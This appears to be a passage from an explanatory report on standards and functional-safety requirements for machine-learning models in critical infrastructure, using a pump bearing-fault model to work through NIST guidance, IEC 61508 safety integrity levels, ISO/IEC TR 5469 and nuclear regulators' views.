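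A voluntary profile can still have legal consequences. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) says the NIST profile replaces no existing framework but could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. For example, if a poisoned pump model missed a fault and someone was hurt, a lawyer might ask why the company had ignored NIST's advice. The benchmark idea is a law firm's prediction, however, and a preliminary draft is a weak basis for a legal claim.

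The planned profile for critical infrastructure would apply more directly to the pump model. Sheh and Stanley's *Concept Note* (2026) gives the example of a plant-monitoring system that engineers harden against adversarial inputs and monitor for changes "outside verified regions of validity". A region of validity is the conditions in which tests have shown that a model works. If the pump model's test data covered flows from 300 to 600 litres a second, a reading of 200 would fall outside the region, and operators would know not to trust the prediction.

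However, limits on each reading would not reveal the cooler-running bearing, because flow, vibration and motor current all stay within their usual ranges. The plant would have to record the bearing type as one of the verified conditions.

Sheh and Stanley also plan to stress fail-safe operation, rigorous testing and measurable steps. They ask the industry which existing policies need reinterpreting to make sense for AI. NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile since.

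NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, is more general than either profile. It is voluntary and covers risks to individuals, organisations and society. Its four functions are to govern, map, measure and manage those risks. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions, and its new name follows the September executive order. Such a general framework can help a company decide who should be responsible for the risk of a missed fault, but it contains no test that an engineer could apply to the pump model.

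### Pass marks, test methods and certificates

A station manager who followed all this advice would still not know whether a model that flags 90% of bearing faults is good enough. In the joint guidance's fictional generator project, for example, the company sets figures for downtime, costs and network capacity, but on accuracy it asks only that detection be "reliable" and false alarms "rare".

The lack of a common test method is probably more serious than the lack of a pass mark. The fixed grid detectors would have met a pass mark of 85% in a trial with ordinary attacks and failed completely in one with tailored attacks. A pass mark therefore means little until someone specifies what the simulated attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed. The joint guidance and the overlay outline both call for testing against attacks but specify neither.

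Of the documents in the table at the start, ISO/IEC 42001 has the most established route to certification, but that certification covers the organisation rather than individual products. A buyer comparing two pump models cannot ask for a certificate showing which one better resists evasion attacks.

The binding rules for American nuclear plants, grids and defence contractors do not require the use of any of these documents. The overlays may be the most likely to enter those rules, because SP 800-171 and the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 both drew many of their measures from SP 800-53. The contractor requirement to analyse changes, for instance, comes from CM-4. The defence department's planned AI framework also has to draw on NIST's work. But a finished overlay would change the existing rules only if the NRC or the defence department adopted it, and contractors are still working to an older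 revision of SP 800-171.

### Would fixed thresholds date too quickly?

Attacks on AI change faster than standards do, which is a reasonable defence for leaving numbers out of these documents. In November 2026, NIST published a draft of a new edition of its attack taxonomy, with a separate index of attacks on AI agents (NIST, 2026). A threshold written in 2023 would probably not have covered agents. The overlay outline refers to the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, so parts of the outline may need revising before the first overlay volume appears.

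A single figure would also suit some plants poorly. Flagging 95% of faults may be more than is necessary for a pump with a standby, but far too little for one that cools safety equipment. Vendors might also train their models to pass the official test and neglect everything else.

These are good arguments against setting one permanent number for every model, but much weaker arguments against a standard test. Bearings wear out in much the same way from year to year, so a method for measuring missed faults and false alarms when there is no attack would stay useful for a long time. A committee could put the simulated attacks in a separate annex and revise it every year.

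The standard could then require suppliers to report how many independent faults the test included, how many the model missed, and what the simulated attacker knew. Each regulator or operator would set a limit based on the consequences of a failure. Buyers could also properly compare the accuracy figures that the AI Act will require, because all suppliers would have run the same test.

Delaying safeguards also carries risks. Pendleton and colleagues note that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They want safeguards in place before AI is so embedded in infrastructure that fixing problems becomes prohibitively expensive. If a plant's operators learn today that their pump model is easy to fool, they can keep inspecting the bearings every three months, but in five years they may have cancelled the inspections and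 let the mechanics go. They would then have to rebuild the maintenance programme while relying on a model they cannot trust.

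## Can a machine-learning component be given a safety function?

A machine-learning component can support a safety function, but a plant would find it very hard to show that the component is reliable enough to perform one alone. Functional-safety standards require evidence of a low failure rate and of a controlled design process, and the second is especially hard to show for a trained model. Designers therefore usually assign the safety function to a simple conventional device that keeps the model within set limits. This works fairly well for the control version of the pump model, but much less well for some grid uses, where no simple device can distinguish a safe command from a dangerous one.

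### Secure but still unsafe

Security measures can prevent tampering with a model, but they don't correct the mistakes it learned in training. A pump-monitoring model that misses 5% of bearing faults would still miss them even if nobody could alter its weights, training data or live readings. An old mechanical temperature switch, by contrast, may be very safe despite having no security features.

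IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. A safety function keeps equipment in a safe state, or returns it to one, when a particular dangerous event occurs, for example by stopping a pump before an overheated bearing starts an oil fire. The forthcoming third edition of part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), has few requirements on deliberate attacks. It requires engineers to consider such attacks when they analyse hazards, and refers them to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family for the rest.

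The security standards do little about evasion, in which an input makes working software compute a wrong answer. The main international document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that gives advice but sets no requirements. TR 5469 says the security standards are adequate for inputs that crash software, but not for evasion.

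### How IEC 61508 sets a safety integrity level

Engineers first estimate how often the dangerous event would happen without the safety function, and decide how often they could tolerate it. Dividing the two gives the highest acceptable chance that the function fails when needed:

allowed chance of failure = tolerable frequency ÷ frequency without protection

Suppose an overheated bearing on one pump would start a fire once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year, and the company will tolerate one fire in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. The safety function may then fail on at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.002 of demands, or one in 500.

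The safety integrity level (SIL) follows from that figure. A SIL 1 function must fail less than once in 10 demands, and each higher level lowers that limit tenfold, to less than once in 10,000 for SIL 4. The pump's figure of 0.002 falls in SIL 2. These limits apply to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year. For functions that work more often or continuously, IEC 61508 sets limits per hour. It leaves the tolerable frequency to be set by the company, its regulator or an industry standard.

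The SIL applies to the complete function, including the sensor, the logic and the switch that cuts power to the motor. BSI's 2025 draft of the new edition, released for comment, confirms that the standard gives no final SIL to part of a function, so strictly speaking nobody can sell a "SIL 2 model". The 95% model misses one fault in 20, which would be good enough for SIL 1 if everything else in the function were close to perfect. The overnight update described earlier cut detection to 90%, which would be too low for SIL 1.

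The evidence must cover how the software was developed as well as how often the component fails. Hardware wears out more or less at random, so engineers can estimate its failure rate, but software fails in the same way every time the same conditions recur, until someone changes the design. Functional-safety engineers call this a systematic failure. Part 3 of IEC 61508 therefore prescribes software development techniques, such as reviews, coding rules and tests of every branch in a program, with stricter requirements at higher safety integrity levels.

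### Why a trained model fits poorly

In a conventional shutdown program, a reviewer can trace each line of code back to a written requirement. For a machine-learning model, training data largely replaces the written specification, as ISO/IEC point out, so the reviewer has few written requirements to trace the model's behaviour to. Fixes are also hard to check separately. If the model handles start-ups badly and engineers retrain it with more start-up readings, its behaviour at full load may change too.

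Code coverage, the share of a program that tests have run, is even less informative. The software that runs the pump model mostly multiplies and adds, so one set of readings may exercise nearly every line. A tester could reach 100% coverage in an hour without learning how many bearing faults the model misses.

TR 5469 goes through IEC 61508-3's tables of techniques one by one. Most of the techniques apply to the ordinary software underneath a model, and the model itself can be tested from outside by comparing its inputs and outputs. Coding rules and static analysis (examining a program without running it) are much harder to apply to the model. The current edition of IEC 61508-3, from 2010, lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. That entry is under review.

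A small model can have few enough possible inputs for a computer to run them all. If the pump model has three inputs with 1,000 distinguishable values each, a computer could probably run all one billion combinations in a day. The harder problem is that nobody knows the correct bearing temperature for each combination.

Engineers could still check a general rule, for example that the model never predicts a bearing temperature above 80 °C. If the system flags any bearing measured at more than 10 °C above the prediction, it would then flag every bearing measured above 90 °C, whatever an attacker did to the vibration and flow readings. But a fixed alarm at 90 °C provides the same guarantee and is far easier to verify.

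### How many tests are enough?

A plant could try to skip the design evidence and rely on testing. Suppose the model fails with probability p each time a fault occurs. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure probability is below p, the plant needs enough tests to make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

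The table applies this to the upper limit of each SIL. The last column shows how long the plant with 200 pumps and 12 real bearing faults a year would take to collect that many faults.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Tests needed, with no failures | Years of real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 | 2.4 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 | 25 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 | 250 |
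| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 | 2,500 |

A model has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 2,000 demands, half the rate SIL 3 allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the number of tests needed to about 4,700.

The result also applies to only one set of weights. If the plant retrains the model every month, each version will encounter about one real fault, and ten years of good service from earlier versions will prove little about the current one. Simulated faults are quicker to collect, but they add evidence only if they are independent.

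The model could meet the statistical requirement for SIL 1. If it misses no more than 12 of 200 test faults, the plant can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. A model that catches 95% of faults would miss ten on average and would pass this test about four times out of five. The plant would still lack the design evidence that IEC 61508 requires, and would have to leave room within the one-in-ten limit for failures of the sensor and the switch.

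Public records of AI in service rarely contain the figures for such a calculation. The fault-detection system at the utility Entergy Louisiana, one of the few documented deployments on a grid, reportedly prevented 536 outages, but that figure doesn't include the faults it missed. If each prevented outage was one detected fault, the system failed about 5% of the time if it missed 28 others, and half the time if it missed 536.

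### What attackers and drift do to the statistics

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the faults the model will meet in service. An attacker breaks this assumption. Suppose a model misses a fault only when the readings form a pattern that occurs once in ten million cases. Random tests will almost never include the pattern, but an attacker who knows it can produce it every time.

If a is the share of faults during which someone is tampering with the readings, and the tampering always works, the overall chance of failure is

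(1 − a) × p + a

A model with p = 0.0005 is well within SIL 3, but tampering during one fault in 100 (a = 0.01) raises its probability of failure to about 0.0105, which meets only SIL 1. Nobody has a reliable figure for a, so the plant cannot correct its test result for attacks.

Drift breaks the same assumption without an attacker. Once mechanics fit the cooler-running bearing, the model will miss some faults of a kind it caught in tests. Test results also go out of date if the model keeps learning in service.

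### Classes of technology and levels of use

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into classes by how well engineers can apply functional-safety standards to it:

- **Class I:** existing standards are enough. A simple formula with a few weights that engineers can read and check might qualify.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can fill the gap with extra methods, such as more testing and monitoring.
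- **Class III:** no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

Deep-learning models usually belong in class II or III. The pump model is probably class II, because it has few inputs and engineers understand the physics of a bearing fairly well. One product can also contain components of different classes, such as a class I software library that runs a class II model.

The report also grades how the AI is used. The pump examples in the table are judgements.

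| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions in a safety-related system | Control version, if the plant relies on it to stop a failing pump |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system but does not make its decisions | Model that checks whether the shutdown sensor is healthy |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety-related system | Tool that drafts the code for the shutdown |
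| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Alarm version next to an independent automatic shutdown |
| D | Is too well separated to affect the safety function | Advisory version working from a copy of the data |

Only level D allows a model to keep learning in service. A model's level also depends on how the plant relies on it. If the plant's safety case assumes that an operator will respond to the model's alarm, the alarm version is part of the safety function. If the plant cancels bearing inspections because of the advisory version, more bearings will overheat and the automatic shutdown will be needed more often, so the model moves from level D to level C.

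A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this advice into requirements. According to BSI, the existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Part 1 contains requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional functions that protect an AI system, and for AI used as a design tool, and engineers are to use it alongside the existing standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3, a set of worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

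The new edition of IEC 61508 will probably depend on TS 22440. In BSI's 2025 draft, part 1 covers class I software, and covers class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It does not cover class III software, although the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs it. Voting on the final text of part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

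### Safety software in nuclear plants

Cybersecurity rules such as 10 CFR 73.54 determine whether a plant must protect a model from attack, while separate standards govern whether the model may perform a safety function. IEC 61513 adapts IEC 61508 to nuclear instrumentation and control systems. According to IEC, its third edition, which replaces the 2011 text, covers new plants and upgrades to existing ones. Plants that follow these standards sort functions into categories A, B and C by their importance to safety, with automatic reactor shutdown in category A. IEC 60880 sets the software requirements for category A, and IEC 62138 sets those for B and C. American plants mostly use comparable standards from the IEEE, an engineering association.

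IEC 60880 also sets requirements for the tools engineers use to produce safety software, and a training program is such a tool because it produces the weights. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), suggests asking whether a tool could introduce a fault, whether it could miss one, and whether engineers can check its output in another way. A training program can introduce faults, and engineers cannot find them by reading the weights.

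The regulators are sceptical about AI in the most important functions. They write that there is currently no way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. Taken literally, the first statement is a little too strong, because testing gives an upper limit on the failure probability, and ISO/IEC accept such statistical limits as part of a safety argument. But the limit holds only while operating conditions resemble the test conditions, and no plant could collect thousands of real demands for a category A function. A modest reliability claim for a model in a less important function seems easier to defend.

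The paper recommends starting from existing nuclear standards, finding the parts that do not fit AI, and covering those gaps with other measures. It also favours the simplest technology that will do the job. The three regulators reported limited experience with AI in nuclear safety and security applications, and considered AI-specific nuclear standards unlikely in the near future. The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and approval by one regulator would not bind the others.

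### Conventional protection around the model

The three regulators suggest getting reliability from the design of the whole system instead of from the AI component. TR 5469 describes several ways to do this. A conventional back-up can take over when a monitor detects a problem, or a supervisor can keep the model's commands within safe limits. Several models can also vote, but this protects the pump less well, because models trained on the same year of readings will tend to miss the same faults. According to Nuclear Engineering International, researchers at the Southwest Research Institute who studied AI for the NRC add that a fail-safe design should recognise unfamiliar inputs and odd outputs and stop errors from spreading.

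Suppose the control version sets the pump's speed to save energy and stops the pump when it detects a failing bearing. Engineers place a simple device with its own temperature sensor and flow switch between the model and the motor. The device stops the pump at 95 °C, after starting the standby pump. It keeps the speed above the minimum needed for cooling, and it passes on the model's stop command only when the standby pump is already delivering water.

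| What goes wrong | What the device does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A poisoned model treats a hot bearing as normal | Switches to the standby at 95 °C | The bearing is damaged, but there is no fire |
| An attacker falsifies the temperature the model receives | The same, using its own sensor | The same |
| False readings make the model stop a healthy pump | Waits for the standby | Cooling continues |
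| After drift, the model chooses too low a speed | Holds the minimum speed | Cooling continues |
| The model switches between the two pumps every few minutes | Nothing, because each command is allowed | Both motors may overheat |
| A bearing loses its oil and seizes within minutes | May react too late | The pump fails |

The device handles the first four cases well, whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary mistake. Engineers could deal with the last two by limiting starts per hour and adding an oil-pressure switch, but only if they anticipate those cases. Each extra rule also restricts the model further. ISO/IEC warn that limits can become so tight that the model merely imitates the limiter.

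Independence between the model and the device matters more than the quality of either. With 12 bearing faults a year, a model that misses 5% leaves 0.6 faults a year for the device to catch. If the device fails once in 100 demands, independently of the model, both will miss a fault about once in 170 years. But if they share a temperature sensor that fails to show one fault in 50, both will miss a fault about once every four years, however good the model is.

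With separate sensors, the device alone would miss a fault about once in eight years. If the operator can accept that rate, the model is a useful extra and needs no SIL. If the operator must count the model's contribution to meet the plant's safety target, the model is part of the safety function again, and the operator has to produce the evidence for it.

### Where conventional protection does not suffice

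A pump with a running standby can safely be switched off, but many grid decisions have no obvious safe state. If a model wrongly disconnects a transformer, neighbouring transformers may overload, and if it wrongly leaves the transformer connected, the transformer may burn. A conventional relay can protect that one transformer, but it cannot determine which choice is better for the wider grid. There is also no obvious safe state for a model that controls when to split a grid into separate parts during an emergency, and a conventional relay cannot determine the better choice there either.

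The three regulators acknowledge that in some uses conventional technology cannot effectively prevent the consequences of an AI failure, and say that AI would be very hard to justify where the consequences are severe enough. A grid operator could cap how much load a model may switch at once, which would limit the damage and give people time to react. But the cap would also restrict the model in a fast-moving emergency, when its speed would be most useful.

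A human in the loop is only a partial substitute. Reactor operators learn to trust their instruments because the instruments are predictable, and the regulators warn that people who trust an AI system the same way may stop checking it.

Some harm builds up too slowly for any protective device to stop. In an example from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, a plant uses AI that is not connected to any safety system to decide which turbine maintenance it can cut. With less maintenance, the turbine trips more often, and some of those trips also shut down the reactor. Each shutdown may work as designed. But if the protection system fails once in 100,000 demands, going from one reactor trip every two years to one a year doubles the expected frequency of a failed shutdown, from once in 200,000 years to once in 100,000.
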